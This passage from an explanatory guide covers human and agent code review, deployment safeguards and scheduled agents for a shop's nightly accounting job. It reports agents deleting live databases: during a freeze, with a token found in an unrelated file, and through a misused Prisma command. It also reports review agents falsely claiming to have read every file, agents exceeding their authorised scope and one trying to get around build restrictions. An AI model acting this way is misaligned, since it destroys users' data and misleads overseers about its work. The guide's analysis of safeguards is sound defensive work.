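How reassuring this is depends on who reviewed the code. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the code. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. That developer could be seen as an independent reviewer, since the agent wrote the code, or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues point out that whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than people's depends on which view one takes. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues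 in which individual reviewers became more lenient with experience, much like the approval fatigue seen with permission prompts.

Large pull requests are also harder to review. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for other agents', probably because Claude Code's were so much larger. Asking an agent for several small pull requests instead of one big one is an easy way to help the reviewer.

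*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, provides the broadest evidence of a bottleneck between writing code and releasing it. Code completion raised the number of commits by 40%, interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, the extra coding led to 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the study found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

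They attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. As a rough illustration, suppose that AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and matter equally. A standard formula with this elasticity gives output as

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling *A* while *H* stays the same raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. The exact figures don't matter much because they depend on the assumption of equal weights, but they show why a large increase in coding can produce a small increase in finished software.

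Review is only one possible bottleneck. People also have to decide what to build, test it with users and prepare releases, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these steps. It therefore doesn't show that removing review would turn a 30% gain into a 180% one.

### Review by other agents

If human attention is scarce, a second agent could review the first one's work. A *code-review agent* reads a pull request and comments on it automatically. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative result from an analysis of 3,109 pull requests from AIDev. Projects merged 45% of the pull requests with comments only from review agents and 68% of those with comments only from people.

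To find out why, they examined 98 pull requests that projects had closed without merging after comments from review agents alone. They calculated a signal ratio for each:

signal ratio = (critical comments + important comments) / all comments

A comment counted as critical if it contained keywords about problems such as crashes, failed builds or security holes, and as important if it contained keywords about design, performance or maintainability. All other comments counted as noise. For 60% of the 98 pull requests, the ratio was 30% or lower.

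This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A comment such as "this could record an order twice" could count as noise because it contains none of the keywords, even though the owner of the nightly job needs to know about the problem. The researchers checked the comments that matched a keyword, but that doesn't recover useful comments without one. Many pull requests also had only a few comments, so a single comment could change the ratio a lot.

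Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noisy feedback contributes substantially to abandonment, but they calculated the ratio only for pull requests that had failed. Merged pull requests might have had just as much noise. A simpler explanation for the low merge rate is that no person was interested enough to comment. In addition, the most common reviewer among the 98 was GitHub's security bot, so the result is weak evidence about how a current language model would perform if asked to do a full review.

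A cited analysis is more persuasive because it measures how often developers addressed review comments. They addressed 60% of comments from people, but between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from review agents, depending on the agent.

Newer models have a different weakness as reviewers. They may not read all the code. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and planted defects in the files. The files fit within every model's context window. Eight of the models ran in their companies' own tools, including Claude Code, Codex and the command-line version of Antigravity.

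In 68% of 1,140 runs, the reviewing agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects. Agents that opened every file still missed 32%, so even a thorough review doesn't show that the code is sound. Requiring agents to use sub-agents made them open more files, but it didn't make them more honest when their reviews were incomplete.

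Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thoroughness, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates will be too high for a job like a 200-line script. A fairly simple remedy is available, since a harness could print a list of the files the agent opened under every review. The researchers got this list from the log, without asking a model.

Agents seem to do better with a narrower question and access to the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a work report with the log. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers just asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. The detector's instructions used patterns from other SWE-chat sessions, so it might do worse on reports from elsewhere. It also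 wouldn't flag the walkthrough for the nightly job, because every claim in it is true.

### Reviewing only the risky changes

Some developers argue that people should review only the changes that could do serious harm. Reviewers can't read everything carefully, and checking spelling fixes in the documentation leaves them less time for payment code. Pipelines and review agents could handle the rest. Some practitioners in the discussions that Agarwal and colleagues collected go further and argue that human review may no longer be necessary.

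The main reply is that somebody has to identify the risky changes before reading them. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* suggests looking more closely at changes that delete a lot or touch many files. That would probably catch some accidents but would miss the retry in the nightly job, which might be five lines in one file. The type of task isn't a safe guide either. Rahman and colleagues found that projects accepted agents' changes to build and pipeline settings more readily than new features, yet a one-line change to a pipeline could switch off the tests that were meant to replace human review.

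Review lets other people learn what the code does as well as find faults in it, and some of the practitioners worry that teams will gradually stop understanding their own software. At the shop, somebody will eventually have to change the nightly job or repair it at short notice, and that will be harder if no person has ever read it.

Selective review still seems better than pretending to read everything, provided that people set the criteria in advance and a program applies them to the diff, not to the agent's description. The criteria could cover anything that writes to the accounts, contacts customers, uses a credential, deletes data, or changes the tests or the pipeline. A team should also review a random sample of the remaining changes. If it merges 200 such changes a month and 5% contain a serious fault, a random sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one faulty change.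 Careful review of the sample would catch few of the faults, but it would soon show the team that its criteria were missing some.

The nightly job is risky because it writes to the accounts and sends email. The owner can compare a few of the staging entries with the original orders herself, but a programmer should read the diff. It is only a couple of hundred lines long, so the programmer has time to consider what would happen if each line that writes to the accounts ran twice.

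## Deploying to live systems: safeguards and failures

Suppose the programmer's review caught the retry fault, and the agent has fixed it by giving each entry an identifier that the accounting database won't accept twice. The nightly job is ready to deploy, which means installing it on a server where it will copy real orders into the shop's accounts. Most mistakes before this point only wasted time, but now they can also damage the shop's records while the person who wrote or reviewed the code is possibly asleep.

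### From merged code to the first live run

A careful release goes roughly like this:

1. The pipeline builds the job. It collects the script and the packages it needs into one bundle, at fixed versions, and runs the tests again.
2. The pipeline installs the bundle on staging and runs it against the staging accounts.
3. It changes the structure of the live accounting database, which needs a new column for the identifiers and a rule that rejects repeats.
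4. It releases the job to a small share of the real work. For a new checkout page, that could mean 5% of the website's visitors. The nightly job has no visitors, but it could copy one order in 20 while the bookkeeper enters the rest by hand.
5. A monitoring program looks for signs of trouble, such as a failed run or a night when the entries don't add up to the orders.
6. If the results look right, somebody raises the share until the job copies every order. If they don't, the pipeline does a rollback and reinstalls the previous version. On its first release the job has no previous version, so the pipeline just switches it off.

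An agent with enough access could do all of this alone. Some of it is much harder to undo than the rest:

| Action | Can somebody undo it? |
|---|---|
| Building the job | Yes, by deleting the bundle |
| Running it on staging | Yes, if staging has no connection to live systems |
| Adding a column to the live database | Yes, but any identifiers in the column go with it |
| Deleting a column or table from the live database | Only from a backup |
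| Installing a new version of the job | Yes, by rollback |
| Writing entries to the live accounts | Not by rollback, but somebody can correct them |
| Sending an email | No |

The entries are easier to correct if the job records its version number on each one. After a rollback, the bookkeeper can then list everything the faulty version wrote.

A database change can also make rollback impossible. Suppose a later version of the job stores totals in cents, and the agent renames the column "total" to "total_cents" in the same release. If the new version is faulty, the pipeline can reinstall the old one, but the old one will look for a column that no longer exists. The usual solution is to add the new column, keep both up to date for a few weeks so that either version of the job works, and then delete the old column in a separate release. When a reviewer sees a deletion in a database change, it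 is worth asking whether it could wait for a later release.

Releasing to a small share limits the damage from a fault but makes rare faults harder to notice. Suppose the job records the wrong total when a customer pays partly with a gift card, and no test covers this case. The shop takes 100 orders a day, and one in 200 is paid this way. If the job copies one order in 20, it handles five a night and has about a 2.5% chance of triggering the fault each night. The chance of triggering it at least once in ten nights is only 22%.

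The shop has a better option, because the bookkeeper already produces the right answers. The job could process all 100 orders every night but write to a separate table, with its emails switched off, while the bookkeeper carries on as before. Over ten nights, there is a 99% chance that at least one gift-card order shows up as a mismatch, and the job's errors never reach the live accounts. But somebody has to investigate the mismatches rather than assume that the bookkeeper mistyped.

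### Protecting the live data

A staged release limits the harm from faulty code, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting the database directly. Live data needs protection that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

Many teams define their infrastructure in code. Files in the repository describe the servers, databases and access rights, and a tool creates or changes the real ones to match. Reviewers can therefore see infrastructure changes in a diff. AWS says that in an earlier version of Amplify, its service for building and hosting applications, the infrastructure code deploys along with the application, and each developer can start a temporary copy in the cloud and tear it down afterwards.

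A small diff can have a large effect. If an agent removes the eight lines that describe the accounting database, the tool that applies the change may delete the database itself. Such tools can generally list what they will create, change and delete before they act. A person approving the change should read this list as well as the diff.

If only the pipeline holds the production password, the agent can propose a release by opening a pull request but has no other way to reach production. The hosting company Railway offers something similar for teams. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says administrators can restrict an environment so that other members can still trigger a deployment but can't see its settings or logs. A pipeline's settings determine what it does, so changes to them need at least as much review as changes to the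 job.

Deletion protection makes the hosting company refuse to delete a database until somebody switches the protection off. It works only if the agent's credential can't be used to switch it off. Delayed deletion hides the data immediately but keeps them recoverable for a set time. Railway allows 48 hours, which may not be enough for a small shop. If an agent deletes the accounts at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks at them until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed.

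Backups are the last resort, so they have to survive whatever destroyed the original. For the shop, this means keeping them in a different account, under a credential that neither the agent nor the pipeline has. Even a good backup lacks anything entered since it ran, so if it runs at 2 a.m. and the deletion happens at 5 p.m., 15 hours of entries are gone. Somebody should also practise restoring one, since a backup program can fail for months without anybody noticing.

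### Deployment tools built for agents

Hosting companies have started to package these safeguards for agents. AWS presented a new version of Amplify at the same November 2026 keynote as Project C2. According to ENTER.CO (2026), Amplify sets up hosting, a database and user logins with one command and takes an application from code to production in under a minute. Agents can start an application, read its logs and reverse a change through a single interface. AWS acknowledges that agents build quickly but don't double-check their work, so Amplify adds private test environments and one-step rollback. A separate toolkit can limit what the agent may do.

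MarketBeat describes a demonstration in which a presenter used a coding agent to connect a database on his own machine, without an AWS account. He then showed the settings for a gradual rollout and a rollback. CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* lists Kiro, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the tools it works with.

This should make good practice easier for people who would otherwise have deployed straight to the live site. The evidence so far consists of AWS's claims and a comment from one start-up, Mica AI, whose technology chief says its agent now deploys changes in seconds instead of 5 to 10 minutes. Faster deployment helps when the change is a repair, but it doesn't help anybody notice that a change is wrong, and one-step rollback won't correct data that a faulty version has already written.

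AWS also announced a preview of database branching, which gives an agent an isolated version of a production database with sensitive data masked. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reports that the feature can connect to existing pipelines. For the shop, a branch would be a big improvement on 20 sample orders because it would contain years of real ones, including the gift cards. Destructive mistakes the agent made in this realistic setting also wouldn't damage the live database. But the masking has to be good enough that a leak from the branch wouldn't expose customers.

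Deployment safeguards matter more as releases become more frequent. According to MarketBeat, an AWS speaker said dozens of Amazon's teams now release code at least ten times as fast as in 2025, though he gave few details of the study behind this claim.

Gayton (2026), in *How agentic coding strains enterprise software delivery*, interviews the head of CloudBees, which sells testing tools to large companies. The executive says testing systems can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce, and expects companies to run only the tests relevant to each change. He also thinks releases will be the next bottleneck once testing and review speed up. He may well be right about the bottleneck, but running fewer tests before more frequent releases makes sense only if monitoring can catch the faults the skipped tests would have found and the release can be rolled back.

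### What happened in five reported losses

The facts are better established in some of the cases below than in others, and in the last one it isn't clear that an agent was responsible. An agent deleting files on a developer's own computer is a different problem, since it rarely affects customers.

| Case | Task | Access | Reported action | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an application during a trial | The live database | Wiped records during a freeze on changes | A technical block to enforce the freeze |
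| AWS, December 2025 | Changes to a cost-management service | A role with too many rights | Deleted and recreated an environment | Peer review for production access |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging | A token for the whole hosting account | Deleted a live storage volume | Delayed deletion for automated requests |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Reworking some pages | A direct connection to the live database | Gave the live database to a tool that empties it | A separate test database |
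| Swedish television series, October 2026 | Unknown | The production company's server | Deleted the finished edit | A working backup |

### Replit and a freeze on changes

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit, a platform where an agent builds and hosts applications, when the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin said this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems (Fortune, 2025).

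The deletion succeeded, so the freeze evidently hadn't removed the agent's permission to change the database and depended on the agent following an instruction. Lemkin later recovered the data, although the agent had told him that a rollback wouldn't work. After a serious accident, it is best to ask the hosting company, not the agent, about recovery.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when some queries returned nothing. This explanation received a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes such an account afterwards from the record of the session and readily fits it to the tone of the question. Records of which commands ran, and under which credential, are much more useful.

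### Kiro and the AWS outage

The AWS case is the most disputed of the incidents in which everyone agrees something went wrong. According to Reuters' summary of a February 2026 Financial Times report, which cited people familiar with the matter, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

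Amazon rejects this version. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and only in one of 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if something happened elsewhere in the company, but it's unclear from them what that was.

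The accounts of the main event conflict less than they appear to. Amazon told reporters it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", so it accepts that they were, and its published rebuttal doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment. The role made a deletion possible, but somebody or something still had to choose to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done this, but it is less obvious that a person would have if the task was an ordinary change to a working system. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, which would be more convincing if it gave error rates with and without them.

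*Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* (Cord Cutters News), a weaker source, reports that Kiro inherited the engineer's access rights, which let it skip the approval from several people that a big change normally needs. Amazon's remedy, which includes mandatory peer review for production access, is consistent with this account.

### PocketOS and the token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to run their bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, it had Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, do some routine work in staging. The company's founder, Crane, gave his side the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a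 single request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS. The volume held the live database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane and Railway agree about the request but disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Crane says he created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete a database. He says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist, including ones tied to a single project and environment, but that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to choose.

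Both seem partly right. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, but he doesn't say they are limited in what they can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains has to work in the live environment, so even one limited to that environment could probably have deleted the live volume. To prevent that, Crane would have needed a token that could only change domains.

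The clearest failure was in how Railway handled deletions. When a person deleted a volume on its website, Railway kept the volume for 48 hours. But it deleted the volume immediately if the request came from a program, which is the route agents are most likely to take.

Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, his customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were. He spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and on 27 April Crane confirmed in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

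So the agent didn't permanently destroy the database, although Crane's post and many headlines suggested it had. The customers still lost a weekend, but a 48-hour delay and an undo button would have cut that to a few minutes. Railway has since extended the delay to requests from programs and to backups.

Crane also points out that both Cursor's instructions and his own project's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands. He concludes that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the hosting company's systems have to enforce the limits. He wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message. This would probably have worked here, though it would be somewhat inconvenient for companies whose scripts legitimately delete volumes every day.

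Part of Railway's response is to steer agents towards tools it has designed for them, with a fixed set of actions and short-lived credentials that aren't stored on disk. Abdelwahab's claim that with these tools "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, because the agent at PocketOS bypassed Railway's safer routes by using a token it had found. An agent with a terminal can do the same wherever someone has left a powerful token on the machine.

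### A live database in place of a test one

The Russian news site SecurityLab retells a Reddit post by a developer who was using Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 to rework the comparison pages of a personal website. He had connected the agent directly to his live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure.

The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in line with the code. It ran the command `prisma migrate diff`, which can use a *shadow database*, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds from the project's saved history of changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma emptied all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then started rebuilding them from an out-of-date history that didn't include two of the tables, so those two disappeared.

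This case is a good argument against relying on permission prompts or simple rules. A hurried developer could easily approve the command, because "diff" usually means a comparison that changes nothing and the dangerous part was an address further along. A rule that blocked the words "delete" and "drop" wouldn't have matched it. Requiring approval for every `prisma migrate` command, as SecurityLab recommends, would at least have stopped the agent long enough for somebody to look. A read-only login to the live database would have been more dependable, because the database would have blocked any attempt to empty its tables.

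The agent stopped a few minutes later and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. He recovered part of the data from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild and refill the site. His post is the only source for the story, so the details are uncertain. The mechanism makes sense, though, and a tired programmer could make the same mistake.

### The lost television season

The most widely repeated story of October 2026, that an AI agent deleted a season of a TV show, has the weakest evidence. The Swedish version of the reality show *The Challenge* lost its finished edit about five weeks before the premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeats a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the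 agent deleted the season.

The broadcaster, TV4, changed its explanation during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this wasn't a case of an AI agent acting independently, and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Later, TV4 said its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

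News outlets interpret these statements differently. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* says Lindqvist flatly denied that an AI agent was responsible, while Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says she stopped short of ruling out AI involvement. "The human factor" could also describe a person who gave an agent too much access, which is close to how Amazon described its own outage. Without a statement from Mastiff or a log from the server, the incident shouldn't count as a confirmed accident involving an agent.

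No one disputes the backup failure. The raw footage survived, but TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to some time in 2027 so that the editors could start again. A restorable copy of the edit would have avoided most of the delay, whether a person or a program deleted the original.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Other cases have had similar publicity. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost his database while using Claude Code to update a website. A count of publicized cases wouldn't show how often agents damage live systems.

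The largest count has the same problem. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. That is about four a day. If people ran 10,000 agent sessions a day in that period, the rate would be one case in about 2,600 sessions, and if they ran a million a day, it would be one in about 260,000. The count also includes much more than damage to live systems, and it misses cases that nobody noticed or made public.

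Some kinds of case are also more likely to be publicised than others. A spectacular loss at a small company gets attention, especially if the agent apologises, while a large company has good reasons to keep quiet. Cases where deletion protection stops an agent usually go unreported. Claude models appear in several of the cases above, but that could be because many people use them.

Benchmarks of operations work could eventually provide a rate. AI Radar's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* mentions a way to score any agent on setting up, diagnosing and troubleshooting systems in live AWS environments. Scores will probably vary a lot by task, as they did on OpenAI's own research work.

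The owner of a live system needs to know how much damage an agent does, as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose two agents each repair 90 outages out of 100. One leaves the system unchanged in all ten of its failures, while the other deletes a database in two of its ten. Their success rates are the same, but the second agent is far more dangerous to use. A good benchmark would put valuable data within the agent's reach and report how often the agent damages it, separately from how often it completes the repair.

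### What companies now require

The rules that companies have adopted mostly put a person or a separate system between the agent and production, as Amazon did with peer review after the Cost Explorer outage. Peer review is slower than letting the agent proceed, but it also applies to people's changes, so its value doesn't depend on proving that AI caused the outage.

At AWS's conference, Delta Air Lines said its agents currently operate under human supervision. MarketBeat reports that Delta has also built a kill switch, which blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold. This would help if an agent kept sending customers wrong answers, but it would do little against a single request that deletes a storage volume, because the data would be gone before any score changed.

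Delta also helped develop AWS Greenlight, which takes a more preventive approach. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) describes it as a preview service that turns plain-language instructions into rules a system can check separately from the model. If the owner wrote "never delete accounting entries", Greenlight is meant to enforce that even if the agent misunderstood or forgot it. The translation of her words into a rule needs checking, since a rule against deleting entries might still permit deleting the whole database.

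An AWS director described an experiment in which an agent trying to complete a build attempted to get around restrictions to obtain a package. She advised developers to contain their agents, give them reliable facts and verify the actions they propose.

The risk extends beyond commercial deployments. In 2026, agents under test at several AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reached outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By December, OpenAI was offering eligible customers early access to a newer model, GPT-6.2 Cyber, according to ETV Bharat.

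Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and one of its own near misses helps to explain why. In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode blocked the commands this time, but a reviewer that misses even a few per cent of such actions isn't enough protection for jobs that expensive.

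Under this advice, the shop's agent could prepare the release, including the database change, but the programmer would start it. Because `prisma migrate diff` looks harmless, the programmer also needs to see more than the command. A useful approval request would state which database is affected, whether it is live, what the command will delete, and how old the newest working backup is. The pipeline should look these facts up itself, because an agent that has mistaken production for staging would repeat the mistake in the request.

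## Automations that run on a schedule or an alarm

The programmer has released the nightly job, which now copies every order at 1 a.m. without using a model. The owner could instead have scheduled an agent to do the job afresh each night. The two are easy to confuse because both produce entries in the accounts and an email, but they go wrong in different ways.

### A fixed program or a recurring agent

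| | Fixed program | Agent that does the job afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The same orders produce the same entries | The method may change from night to night |
| Cost of a run | Almost nothing | Model usage every time |
| Unexpected input | It stops, or applies a rule that no longer fits | It improvises, well or badly |
| Audit | One script to read, plus its changes | A separate log for every night |
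| Typical silent failure | The same mistake whenever the same condition occurs | A convincing report of incomplete work |

Predictability matters mainly because it makes past results useful as evidence. If the script has copied 3,000 orders correctly over 30 nights, it will handle the same kinds of order the same way tomorrow, unless somebody changes the code or something it depends on. An agent that has succeeded on 30 nights could still fail on up to about 10% of nights, by the 3/*n* rule used for the prompt-injection tests, and the count more or less starts again when the vendor changes the model.

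The cost depends on how often the job runs. A nightly job that uses 300,000 tokens at an average of $5 per million would cost $1.50 a night, or about $550 a year, which is far less than paying somebody to copy the orders by hand. But an agent that checks something every minute, at one cent a check, would cost over $5,000 a year.

The agent copes better than the script with unexpected input. Say an update to the shop's software renames the column "total" to "order_total". The script would stop with an error, and the owner would lose a night's entries while somebody repaired it. The agent would probably find the new column and carry on. But if the update also added a "subtotal" column that leaves out tax, the agent might pick that one, and with no error message the owner might get a month of slightly wrong entries. The agent also reads customers' delivery notes every night, and each run is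 another chance for an instruction planted in them to change what it does, whereas the script only copies the text.

The agent's mistakes are also harder to trace. If the script gets gift-card orders wrong, it gets them all wrong, so the bookkeeper can find them with one search. An agent might copy 90 of 100 orders one night, miss a different handful the next week, and report both times that it copied everything. The figures in the nightly email should therefore come from a fixed query that compares the shop's orders with the accounts, whether a script or an agent does the copying.

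In both cases, a job that never starts sends no email, and people are bad at noticing a missing email. The usual remedy is a small program on another machine that alerts somebody if it hasn't recorded a successful run by, say, 7 a.m.

The fixed program is clearly better for the nightly job. Kiro's *Cron & scheduling*, the documentation for scheduling Amazon's agents, likewise recommends a script for any check that doesn't need a model's reasoning. A recurring agent makes more sense when every case needs reading and judgement, as with customer complaints or failed builds, and when a mistake would only produce a wrong suggestion.

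### Calling an agent only for exceptions

The owner can also combine the two. The script copies the orders that fit its rules, puts the rest in a separate table, and starts an agent to look at those. The agent has a read-only login to the shop and the accounts. It writes a suggestion beside each order, and the bookkeeper decides in the morning.

Suppose the agent gets one order in 20 wrong. If it copied all 100 orders, it would add five wrong entries to the accounts each night. If it saw only the two odd ones, it would make one wrong suggestion every ten nights, and the bookkeeper could still reject it.

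This works only for exceptions that the script can recognise, such as a missing total or a foreign currency. An order that a customer changes later looks normal when the script first reads it, so the script would never pass it to the agent. The script also needs a limit on the number of exceptions. If 60 of 100 orders are exceptions one night, the cause is probably a change in the shop's software, and it would be better for the script to stop and alert a person than to collect 60 suggestions.

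If the same exception keeps coming back, the agent can propose a new rule for the script in a pull request. Once a programmer has reviewed and merged it, the script handles those orders itself.

AWS describes a similar arrangement for repairs after an incident. A fixed pipeline starts the command-line version of Kiro with a description of the proposed remedy. The agent edits the application or the files that define its infrastructure and opens a pull request. A developer reviews it, and merging it triggers the deployment. The example command lets the agent read and write files and run shell commands without asking, so in practice its limits during the run are the build machine's credentials and network access.

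### Scheduled agents in current tools

Google's Antigravity has an Automations page, which *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) describes as the list of tasks that run on a schedule. TecnoAndroid reports that since version 2.29 the page has separated tasks into scheduled, always active and paused, and shown when each last ran and will next run. The last-run time helps users spot a task that has stopped, but it doesn't show whether the task did the right thing. In an ordinary project, commands run on the user's computer, so a scheduled task presumably needs that computer to be on.

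Amazon's documentation for Kiro Crew is more detailed. Crew is a workspace for agents that keep their memory between sessions, and it can start one in several ways:

- A *scheduled job* runs a prompt, a script or a single command at set times.
- A *heartbeat* checks something every 60 seconds, such as a pull request, and reports only when it changes.
- A *webhook* is a web address that another program can call to start a session, for example when a build fails. Crew offers this as a preview and requires an access token.

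Scheduled runs in Kiro can't use the temporary "approve everything in this session" permission that a person can give while working with the agent. Kiro treats recurring approval as a bigger risk than approval for one session. Lists of forbidden actions still apply to scheduled runs, but so does a global override called YOLO. Anyone who has turned on YOLO for convenience has therefore turned it on for scheduled runs too.

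Each run is limited to 30 minutes unless the user changes the limit, and users can set a job to pause after a chosen number of failures in a row. The results, along with the time and credits used, go to the dashboard and, if the user has set it up, to a private Slack message. If a run fails, a button opens a new chat containing the end of the log so an agent can help find the cause, but the button doesn't rerun the job.

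The scheduler could reintroduce several of the nightly job's faults. If Crew's main program is down at 1 a.m., it doesn't make up the missed run later. The shop's script would catch up the next night, because it continues from the last order number it copied, but an agent told to "copy yesterday's orders" would miss a day's orders. A run that was under way when the program stopped may start again after a restart, so Kiro advises checking the schedule if a job has outside effects that shouldn't happen twice. The database's rule against repeated identifiers protects the accounts, but no similar rule prevents a second email to the owner. A job with no time zone set may run on UTC, and 1 a.m. UTC is evening in New York, when customers are still ordering.

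AWS announced Shared Kiro Crew at the same conference as Project C2. It lets a team share one set of agents with common memory, skills and schedules. According to ENTER.CO, each crew has its own identity, permissions and budget for model use. The crew's pull requests appear under its own name, and any colleague can take over a failed task. CIOL lists reviewing code, updating dependencies and investigating alerts among the recurring duties a team can assign. Franzen reports in *AWS launches agentic AI Kiro bots with memory* that a related feature, Kiro bots, provides persistent agents that handle these duties and coordinate other agents.

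A separate identity is better than borrowing an engineer's login because it lets a team give the agent fewer rights than any of its members has, and see afterwards which changes the agent made. *Trust and security top of mind* (ITPro, 2026) describes how AWS is extending the idea with a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity and its own credentials. A separate budget limits what a runaway job can spend, but somebody has to notice when a job stops because its money ran out. With a shared crew, it would be wise to name one person to receive the failure messages, since if eight people get a notice, each can easily leave it to the others.

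Other companies' agents can run this way too. Crew can run new sessions on Claude Code or Codex, a feature that Kiro labels a preview. A team does not need a dedicated product. Any scheduler can start Claude Code without an interactive session, and GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, can start a command-line agent at set times or when something happens in a repository. Somebody has to set the permissions in advance, as with any unattended run.

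OpenAI's Codex also has automations. Sacra's *AI Incident Investigator for Migrations* summarizes an interview with a product manager who uses them alongside an Anthropic product. It describes an agent that started with a ticket about one customer's broken form, searched the code and the database, and traced the fault to a mistake in moving the form from an older system. This is a single anecdote, but it shows the kind of job where a fixed program would be little help.

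### An agent that investigates alarms

The most detailed account of a triggered agent comes from the Amazon team that runs the servers behind Kiro. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, explains that one drop in availability could mean a surge in demand, fraud, a bad deployment or a badly set alarm, and that each possibility requires searching different logs. The process works like this:

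1. An alarm opens a ticket. A fixed program watches the queue and starts one agent session per ticket.
2. The agent sees an index of 107 *playbooks*, which are written instructions for particular situations, and loads the one that matches. Putting them all in the context fails at about the tenth, because it fills up with instructions for other alarms.
3. The agent queries logs and measurements to rule out explanations. For ambiguous judgements, it consults models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence.
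4. It posts a diagnosis on the ticket and links each claim to the query behind it.
5. The engineer on call reads the diagnosis and chooses what to do.

In the main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling partway through. The diagnosis was on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It narrowed the cause to either a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity, and the engineer had to decide whether to fix the bug or escalate the problem.

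In a more impressive example from a week earlier, an alarm had looked like a capacity problem affecting a whole model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two isolated groups of servers. That finding led to a hidden bug in another system the service relied on.
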